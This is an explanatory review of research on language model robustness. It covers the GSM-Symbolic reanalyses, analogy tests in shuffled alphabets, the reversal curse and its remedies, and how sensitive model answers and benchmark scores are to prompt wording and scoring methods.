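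Neither observation is strong evidence for that hypothesis. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) shows that chance alone would produce variation of this size. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(Np(1 − p)). For 100 questions and p = 0.8 that is 4, so the model should score between 72 and 88 on about 95% of sets. The gap between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets was just over 12 points, well within the variation expected from chance.

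The same uncertainty affects the score on the 100 original questions. When Ivanova and her coauthors accounted for it, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed weak evidence of a decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as exact. They later added an appendix conceding that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, which they don't accept.

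The new questions may also have been harder. In the template the critics examined, the original problem involved 62 toys, while the new versions used between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers, even when they set up the problem correctly. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the critics estimated that the larger numbers would lower accuracy on that template by 4.5 percentage points. Its actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points. Extra conditions have a similar effect because they add steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get three steps right 86% of the time and five steps right 77% of the time.

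A larger reanalysis supports much of this criticism. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and compared each original question with its own variants. Eight models showed a significant change. The new questions did have larger numbers overall, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of them. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under every alternative format they tried for the worked examples in the prompt. They found only two models whose results had no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. All the models were small by current standards, so the reanalysis doesn't show how larger ones behave.

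The drop caused by irrelevant details is much more robust. Ivanova and her coauthors confirmed that it was significant for all 25 models. Its meaning is less certain, because a reader may reasonably assume that a detail is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the post used new details written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. When the post kept only the questions whose added detail GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 points.

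That was also true of GPT-4o, so newer models' greater ability can't be the whole explanation. At least part of the original drop may have come from ambiguous questions. But GPT-5.5 kept only 117 of 945 questions, and a model is a poor judge of what would mislead models. It may have discarded questions with details that confuse AI systems but that nearly any person would ignore, such as the small kiwis. A better test would have people decide which details are irrelevant, then measure how often those details mislead people and models.

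### Letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers did test people in the dispute over analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and has to change a new string in the same way. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at UCLA, reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve these and several other kinds of analogy about as well as people.

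Skeptics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore gave people and GPT-3 problems in an invented alphabet and increased the step between letters from one to two. In an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q. With a step of two, the final k becomes b and the final r becomes a. The models did worse on these problems.

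Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar result in early 2024 and extended it later that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several altered alphabets. Following Wu and colleagues, they checked whether the models understood the alphabets by asking which letter comes just before or after a given one. The GPT models lost more accuracy than people did when the alphabet changed. Lewis and Mitchell argued that the models' success on ordinary letter strings depended on resemblance to their training data.

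Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A model must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve the problems, and language models were known to count badly. The comprehension check can't rule out poor counting as the cause of errors, because finding the next letter doesn't require measuring a two-letter step.

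They tested the explanation by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It typically used code to find the letters' positions but worked out the analogy itself. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with code its accuracy was not significantly different from theirs, and it usually explained its correct answers accurately.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer but let the version with code reason at length. Some or all of the improvement may have come from that reasoning. A fairer test would have included a third version that could reason at length but couldn't run code. The version with code also answered only 120 problems, too few to rule out a modest difference from people.

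Even if counting caused every failure, the two sides would still disagree about what the failures show. Webb and his coauthors want to know whether GPT-4 can reason by analogy, so they try to remove other obstacles, as psychologists do when they test young children. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs it to complete the whole task, including the counting. But the cause matters to that person too, because it helps predict other failures. If counting is the weakness, the model should also struggle with other tasks that need exact positions in a list, and a tool that counts should fix all of these failures.

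### Whether people do worse too

One objection to all these experiments is that people also find unfamiliar versions harder. Few adults could add in base 9 as quickly and accurately as in base 10. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might do worse when time is limited and still succeed if they could work slowly and revise. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may not have had a comparable chance to work that way.

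Webb and colleagues gave 196 people six shuffled-alphabet problems each. About half the people got problems with a step of one, and the rest got problems with a step of two. People did significantly worse with the larger step, as GPT-4 did. About 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

This shows that people and GPT-4 can find the same change difficult. But everyone in Webb's experiment used a shuffled alphabet, so it doesn't show that shuffling hurts them equally. Lewis and Mitchell tested this more directly by comparing people and models across different alphabets, and found that the models' performance dropped more.

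The objection therefore weakens the claim that a drop in accuracy proves a lack of reasoning. It does less to justify trusting a model on a changed task because it did well on the familiar version. People who find base 9 harder than base 10 will presumably expect a model to do worse in it too, so they wouldn't be surprised by a drop the same size as their own. They misjudge the model when its drop is much larger or smaller than theirs, or when a change that makes no difference to them, such as decoding an unlikely sentence instead of a likely one, greatly affects the model's accuracy.

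### What remains in 2026

Newer models handle many of these changes much better, but familiarity still affects some of them. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) measures how far models' accuracy falls when they answer from a database altered to contradict real-world facts instead of the original. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small model from OpenAI, lost no accuracy on questions that required only looking up an entry. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on questions that required more work, such as combining tables, and by 19 points on the hardest ones. Stronger models did better, but their accuracy still fell.

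A user who checked GPT-5.4-Mini on a few simple lookups would therefore see no sign of the problem. The authors argue that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder, much as a model may answer the well-known version of an altered riddle. Part of the gap could also come from the original database, where a model can get a hard question right by remembering the fact without working through the tables. Testing models on databases about invented people and places would help separate these explanations, because the models would have no remembered facts to help or mislead them.

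MGSM-Pro, described on Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, applies the GSM-Symbolic method to school mathematics problems in nine languages. In many of the languages with little training text, accuracy dropped sharply when only the digits changed. A model that handles new numbers in English may therefore fail on the same kind of question in another language.

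## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on "A is B" to answer correctly when asked about the same fact from B to A. A person who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who Tereshkova was and can also name the first woman in space. A model trained on that sentence may be able to do only the first.

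### Invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect with facts that no model could have seen. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. Thirty of the resulting facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty more appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. The team paraphrased each fact 30 times, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences and tested it with new wording.

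The largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 50.0% of the time when the question followed the trained order. When the question reversed that order, the model scored 0.1% or less on both sets of facts.

Guessing at random among 30 names would have been right 3.3% of the time, so the model did worse than chance. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and found a likely reason (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). After a description, the fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed descriptions in training, and those names belonged to people other than the one described.

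A model that scored zero could still have partly learned the fact, if the correct name had become more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same training data. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. In 11 of them, the random name was slightly more likely on average.

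More data, different training settings and a different model family, Llama, did not help. Fine-tuning isn't the cause either, since Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic data. They concluded that language models can't look up facts in reverse, whatever the size of the model or its training data, and so can't serve as databases.

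### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect in facts GPT-4 had already learned. They asked it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It named the parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then gave it each of those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time (a chart in the paper gives 28%), even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

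The 33% figure covers only parents GPT-4 had just named, so ignorance of the fact can't explain the failures. The team doesn't report a chance rate for this test, but a random guess at the name of a parent's child would almost never be right.

This test is weaker evidence than the one with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 saw in training, or in which order. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. The original Llama models had no such training but still showed the same gap.

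Fame probably accounts for much of the asymmetry. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) compared two sets of parent-child facts from the database Wikidata. In one set the child had an English Wikipedia article, and in the other only the parent did. Open models judged facts about the famous children more accurately when the sentence began with the child, and facts about the famous parents more accurately when it began with the parent, probably because writing about a well-known person tends to make that person the subject of the sentence. The two sets also differed in era and kinds of names, so fame may not be the only cause.

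### Why learning B after A need not teach A after B

Most language models work from left to right. They calculate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probability of each part given what came before it:

P("A is B") = P(A) × P("is" | A) × P(B | "A is").

Training on the sentence adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise this product. It makes A more likely at the start of a sentence, "is" more likely after A, and B more likely after "A is". The product does not include the probability of A after "B is", so training does not directly raise that probability.

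It could still rise as a side effect. Write g₁ for the direction in which the model's numbers must move to make B more likely after "A is", and g₂ for the direction that makes A more likely after "B is". A small training step of size η along g₁ changes the log-probability of A after "B is" by about

η × (g₁ · g₂).

The dot product g₁ · g₂ is positive if the two directions largely agree and zero if they are unrelated. Training does nothing to make them agree. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which an update may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A, but nothing makes it add information about A to the representation of B, because the update doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

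Probability theory does link the two directions. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose 30 names are equally common, and a model gives each name's correct description a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among the other 29 descriptions. Every description is then equally common too, so by Bayes' rule, the correct name should have a probability of 0.5 given its description. A left-to-right model can break this rule because it treats "A is B" and "B is A" as different strings and calculates their probabilities separately. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a model learning the joint probability of A and B when it is split into steps one way, but not when it is split another way.

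Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other, and GPT-3 got between 97% and 100% right at every size. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it from training. Training also rewards this skill directly, since documents often state a fact and then restate it the other way round. Very small models may lack the skill. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that models on the scale of GPT-2 show a reversal curse even within the prompt, and can get a father-son relation backwards just after reading it.

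### Training on both directions

The simplest remedy is to show the model both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. The researchers argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

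Lampinen and colleagues used models' ability to reverse facts within a prompt to improve fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash got almost no reversals right when fine-tuned on Berglund's celebrity dataset, but nearly all of them right when the whole dataset was in its prompt. The researchers then gave a model the training sentences in a prompt, had it write rephrasings and reversals, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well as the one with the dataset in its prompt.

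They also found that the curse was milder when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning then produced some correct reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird".

Other remedies change what the model has to predict. In one, developers hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions of this method with ordinary training, which left models scoring near zero on reversals. One version used models built to fill in blanks, and the other used left-to-right models that read a sentence with a blank and then had to write out the complete sentence.

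| Share of reversals correct | Fill-in-the-blank model | Left-to-right model trained with blanks | Either model, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund's celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column supports the explanation based on training. Both methods failed completely when the model never had to predict A from the rest of the sentence, even though it could still read A and B together.

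Diffusion language models apply the same idea throughout training. They start from a text made up entirely of blanks and fill them in, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested one such model, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given a line, LLaDA produced the next one 48.8% of the time and the previous one 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o produced the next line 82.7% of the time, but the previous one only 34.3% of the time.

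However, training a model to fill in blanks doesn't always prevent the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) finds that diffusion models are still susceptible to it, partly because their training data contain more facts in one order than in the other. Seo and Lim trained models on sentences of the form "the child's parent is" with randomly placed blanks, but when asked to name a parent's child, the models were right less than 3% of the time. This may be because filling in the child's name before "parent is" differs from producing it after "child is". Coda-Forno's models, by contrast, had seen many other facts stated in both directions.

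### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have combined a fact and its reverse into one piece of knowledge, or it might have learned each separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a combination by comparing the patterns of activity in their repaired models just before completing a fact and just before completing its reverse. The two patterns were far apart. In the left-to-right model trained with blanks, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one.

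The evidence is limited because the distances come from 20 facts and the classifier could detect only linear relations. But it suggests that these remedies treat only the symptom, by giving the model a second entry to look up.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, think the underlying difficulty is recognizing the same thing in two roles. They trained ordinary left-to-right models on facts that represented each person by a single symbol instead of a multi-part name. The models saw many facts in both directions and others in only one, and were tested on the missing reversals. The models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. A score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first, and always ranking second would give 0.5. When Wang and Sun gave the same people two-part names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

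This result complicates the explanation above. The models with single symbols also never had to predict A after B for the facts in the test, yet they learned the general rule that facts can be reversed. So a model can learn to reverse facts even though left-to-right training doesn't reward it for doing so.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names make it hard for a model to reverse facts. A model represents a person one way when reading the name and another way when about to produce it, and may never connect the two. People with similar names also share parts of their representation, so learning about one disturbs what the model has learned about the other. A model that predicted the representation of the next person, instead of the words of the name, could reverse facts well. It did worse as more people shared a first or last name, but adding a memory component that kept the names apart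 recovered much of the loss. Wang and Sun concede that the design depends on knowing in advance where each concept is represented, which is easy in an artificial dataset but hard in ordinary text.

### A failure of logic or of recall

If A and B are the same person, then "B is A" follows from "A is B". Berglund and colleagues describe the curse as a basic failure of logical deduction in training, though they call this a simplification. Models make the inference almost perfectly when the premise is in the prompt, so they understand it. They fail when they have to recall the premise from training, which looks more like a problem of memory than of logic.

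People also recall some things more easily in one order than in another. They recite the alphabet more slowly backward than forward, and most would find it hard to give the line before a famous line of poetry, so GPT-4o's gap on the Chinese poems is not very strange. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models, where learning a fact in one order gave no detectable help in recalling it in the other.

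The strongest support for the memory account comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, which the best models could do for 95% to 98% of the facts. Models still had more trouble recalling stored facts when the question reversed the order of the original text. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

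Multiple choice doesn't fully establish this, because the model can work from the options. If asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club, it can check where each listed band first played, which is the direction it learned. Lampinen and colleagues also scored a list of possible names, but without showing the list to the model, and their fine-tuned model still failed. The experiments used different models and facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

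Seo and Lim used this kind of checking. Their models rarely produced the right child when asked about a parent. But given 64 candidate children, the models picked a correct one 88% of the time when they judged how well the parent's name followed each child's. When they judged how well each child's name followed the parent's, they were right 73% of the time, even after a correction for how common the names were. A printed phone book is similar. It lists the owner of every number, and anyone can quickly check whether a number belongs to a given person, but finding the owner from the number alone means reading through the book.

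Whether a model can recall a fact in response to different forms of request may also depend on what it learned earlier. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained one model on facts expressed in five forms and another on the same facts as plain statements. Both models then learned new facts only as statements. They recalled the new facts about equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed sharply when the request took another form. The experiment didn't involve reversals, but it shows that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it for some requests that a person would consider equivalent.

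### Newer models, with and without reasoning

On Calderon's Wikipedia facts, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it reason before answering helped more with the reversed questions, shrinking the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors may do better.

The gap is much smaller than GPT-4's on celebrity parents, but comparing the two results can't measure progress between the models. The facts Calderon tested were less lopsided, and many of them probably appear online in both orders, so a model can answer such questions without having learned to reverse anything.

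Experiments that control the training data show less improvement. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason about Berglund's invented celebrities. In its successful answers, the model proposed names it had learned and checked what it had learned about each. It did better than models with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than a model given the facts in its prompt. This method works only if the model proposes the right name, which is harder with millions of people to consider than with a few dozen.

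Calderon and colleagues didn't let the models search the web. Search should remove most of the difficulty when it finds a page that states the fact in either order, because the fact is then in the prompt. It helps less with private or obscure facts that no search will find.

### Two questions about one fact

The questions "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" test the same piece of knowledge in a person. Human task similarity between them should therefore be very high, though none of these teams asked people to predict a model's answers. But model task similarity can be zero. In Berglund's experiment with invented celebrities, the model had about zero chance of answering the reversed question correctly whether or not it had answered the original, so a correct answer to the original was no reason to expect a correct answer to the reverse.

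Even GPT-5 sometimes recalled a fact in one direction but not the other. Without reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of the facts in the original order and 74% in reverse, so about 11% or more of the facts it recalled in the original order must have failed in reverse. The share could be higher, because it may have recalled some facts only in reverse.

This matters most to someone who fine-tunes a model on their own records. Suppose a company trains a model on a staff directory with entries such as "Maria Lopez is the fire warden for the third floor". An employee tests it by asking who Maria Lopez is, gets the right answer and concludes that the model has learned the directory. During a fire drill, the employee asks for the third-floor warden, and the model names someone else on the staff. The company could make this error much less likely by writing each entry in both orders before training, or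 by putting the directory in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

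## Same question, different wording or format

A language model can answer the same request differently when only the wording or layout changes, which is called prompt sensitivity. This matters for trust because people usually try out a model with one wording, while later users will phrase the same request in their own ways.

### Colons and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied the layout of prompts that show a model one or five solved examples before the question. They wrote a grammar in which each part of the prompt has a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon, a dash or a new line) and a slot for the text. A program generates equivalent formats by varying the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of any answer options. The labels'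 wording and the solved examples stay the same, and rules exclude layouts that nobody would write.

In each of these pairs from the paper, only the separators or the capital letters differ. An ellipsis marks where the text goes.

| One format | Accuracy | Equivalent format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| passage:… answer:… | 4.3% | passage … answer … | 82.6% |
| input:: … output:: … | 41.8% | input::… output::… | 61.6% |
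| COMMENT: … ANSWER: … | 61.4% | comment: … answer: … | 71.4% |

The team defined the spread for a task as the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so they used Thompson sampling, which concentrates on the most promising formats. The program keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half its tests to look for the best format this way and the other half to look for the worst. For a task with 320 formats and 2,500 questions, this came within 2 percentage points of the true spread after checking 5% of the format-question pairs.

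Across 53 tasks, with only ten random formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The paper's best-known figure is a 76-point gap on one task for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models had the same problem. In a search of 320 formats, the biggest gap was 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56.2 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's median spread was only 6.4.

These figures compare the best and worst formats, so they grow as researchers try more formats. A user who picks one format would usually see a smaller effect. In a test of 500 formats per task, the median standard deviation was about 4 points. It is also hard to recommend good formats, because their rankings change between models. A format that beat another with LLaMA-2-7B also beat it with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

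### Paraphrased instructions and model rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of instructions rather than their layout. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the paraphrases that changed the meaning, and kept about 175 to 240 per task. The ranking of models often depended on the paraphrase. On one task, the open model T0pp ranked first among 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46.

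The change in T0pp's rank comes from a pair of paraphrases chosen because their rankings disagreed most. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so chance could reorder models with similar scores. But chance can't explain all the differences, since they found statistically significant differences between paraphrases on 21 of the 25 tasks.

When they asked an older OpenAI model which of two words rhymed with a third, changing a comma to a colon raised its accuracy from 8% to 85%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so ignorance of rhymes can't explain the 8%. The model may have misread the question or answered in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

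### Three sources of variation

A model's answers can vary for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is random sampling, in which a model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually chooses among them at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The second is rewording that preserves the meaning, and its effect on answers is called prompt sensitivity. The third is a change in the task, such as replacing base 10 with base 9, or removing the answer options so that the model has to produce an answer rather than recognize one. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could score below 25% when they had to complete a text.

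Repeating each prompt helps separate the effect of rewording from that of random sampling. If a model answers correctly with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, two attempts at the first wording disagree (one right, one wrong) with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). One attempt at each wording disagrees with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). A model answers the two invented questions below correctly 70% of the time on average.

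| | Wording has no effect | Wording matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with wording A | 70% | 95% |
| Correct with wording B | 70% | 45% |
| Two attempts at the same wording disagree (average of A and B) | 42% | 29.5% |
| Attempts at different wordings disagree | 42% | 54.5% |

Someone who tried each wording once on the first question would see the result change 42% of the time and might blame the wording, though the wording has no effect. On the second question, changing the wording adds 25 percentage points of disagreement, the square of the gap between the two success rates, (0.95 − 0.45)². *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that sampling accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in models' output on creative tasks. Researchers who run each prompt only once can't distinguish variance from sampling from an effect of wording.

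In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five attempts at each wording. Answers differed more between wordings than between repeated attempts in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the model could answer only about 1% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers from the open model Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

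### One hundred attempts at each question

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, repeating each question 100 times for each version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

Politeness greatly changed how accurately GPT-4o answered some questions. It answered one question correctly 61 points more often with one of these openings, and another question 63 points more often with the other. The paper lists only the largest of 198 gaps, but these are too large to be due to chance, since with 100 attempts per prompt the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points. Across all the questions, the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Only one of six comparisons of overall performance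 was statistically significant, with GPT-4o mini doing about 6 points better with "please". Users therefore can't count on politeness to help, though it may determine whether a particular answer is right.

The researchers also removed an instruction that told the model how to format its answer. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell from 30% to about 22%, but the share it got right on most attempts hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent without helping it solve more questions. Grading may account for part of the difference, because a question would not count as right on all 100 attempts if the scoring program failed to recognize even one correct answer.

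### The case against the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They criticize two common methods. Rigid matching looks for exact wording, so it may mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable as its choice, without having the model write an answer.

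The team tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. They scored the results conventionally and then with a second language model as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the response, and used it to check whether the two answers meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers.

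Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The first three rows cover four open models, and the last covers all seven models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
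| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH supports the argument especially well because its conventional scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, and its results were stable without a judge. Replacing the judge with a model from another company hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge, and human graders largely agreed with the judge.

The criticism applies to both earlier studies, since Sclar's team used likelihood scoring and rigid matching, and Mizrahi's used exact matching for many tasks. Sclar's data support it. Removing the colons from the "passage" format raised accuracy by 78 points under likelihood scoring but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under rigid matching. The 78-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how well the model could classify the passages. Sclar's team also found that under rigid matching, low accuracy often coincided with a failure to give any valid option.

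Rigid matching is still the relevant test in some settings. If a company's software accepts only the letter of an option, it will fail on a correct answer written as a full sentence, even though a person would easily understand it.

### What survives the criticism

Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy is fairly stable, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. Their human graders checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers present these as high rates of agreement. But on GPQA Diamond, the difficult science benchmark that Meincke's team also used, the verdict changed under at least one template for almost half the questions. This standard is strict, since one different verdict in 12 counts as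 disagreement. Random sampling can't be the main cause of the differences, though, because the models always chose the most probable next word.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in about 20 models, using judges to grade open-ended answers and mathematical checks to grade equations. The models ranked almost the same by average accuracy over many wordings as by accuracy on the original wording. But for the median model, whether the answer was right depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of general-knowledge questions, and 20% to 24% of questions in mathematics and tool use. Random variation in the computing hardware and software accounts for a small part of this sensitivity.

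Changing a question's wording or format can therefore still change a model's answers to individual questions, but it doesn't cause enormous swings in average accuracy, at least when a capable model answers freely and the grader understands the answer. The graders are also language models, however, and their verdicts can depend on how researchers word the grading instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 such prompts and found no feature of the wording, such as length or choice of verb, that consistently made different graders agree more.

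### Measurements on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful version tested.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
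| Stray characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's average score but lowered GPT-5's by almost 6 points. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in ordinary use. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some changes in individual answers may be random.

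Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of each task. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely, and the newest models generally showed modest gains. The paper measured this sensitivity by dividing accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it would miss any new failures that were offset by new successes.

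Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that use images to score how well a written instruction was carried out. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to paraphrasing but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores more sensitive.

On some tasks, rewording has little or no detectable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both a watercolor and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices. *PRISM* (2026), which evaluates AI reviewers of scientific papers, reworded the prompts it uses to extract points from reviews. The points extracted with the new wording overlapped with the original points about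 as much as points from two runs of the same prompt overlapped with each other.

### One successful wording as evidence

To a person, two wordings of a question are the same task, so success on one seems to guarantee success on the other. How far that is true of a model depends on how often its results differ between wordings. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly under each of two wordings, and its results disagree on a share d. Half of those disagreements are successes on the first wording that become failures on the second. The chance of success on the second wording after success on the first is therefore

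M(B | A) = 1 − d / (2p).

If a model is right 60% of the time and has the disagreement rates of Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, its chance of succeeding again after one success is about 94% with the same wording, but only 86% with different wording. The warehouse manager in the earlier example needed a success rate above 90% for delegation to save money. A successful test would therefore justify reusing the tested prompt, but not letting staff phrase the request however they liked.

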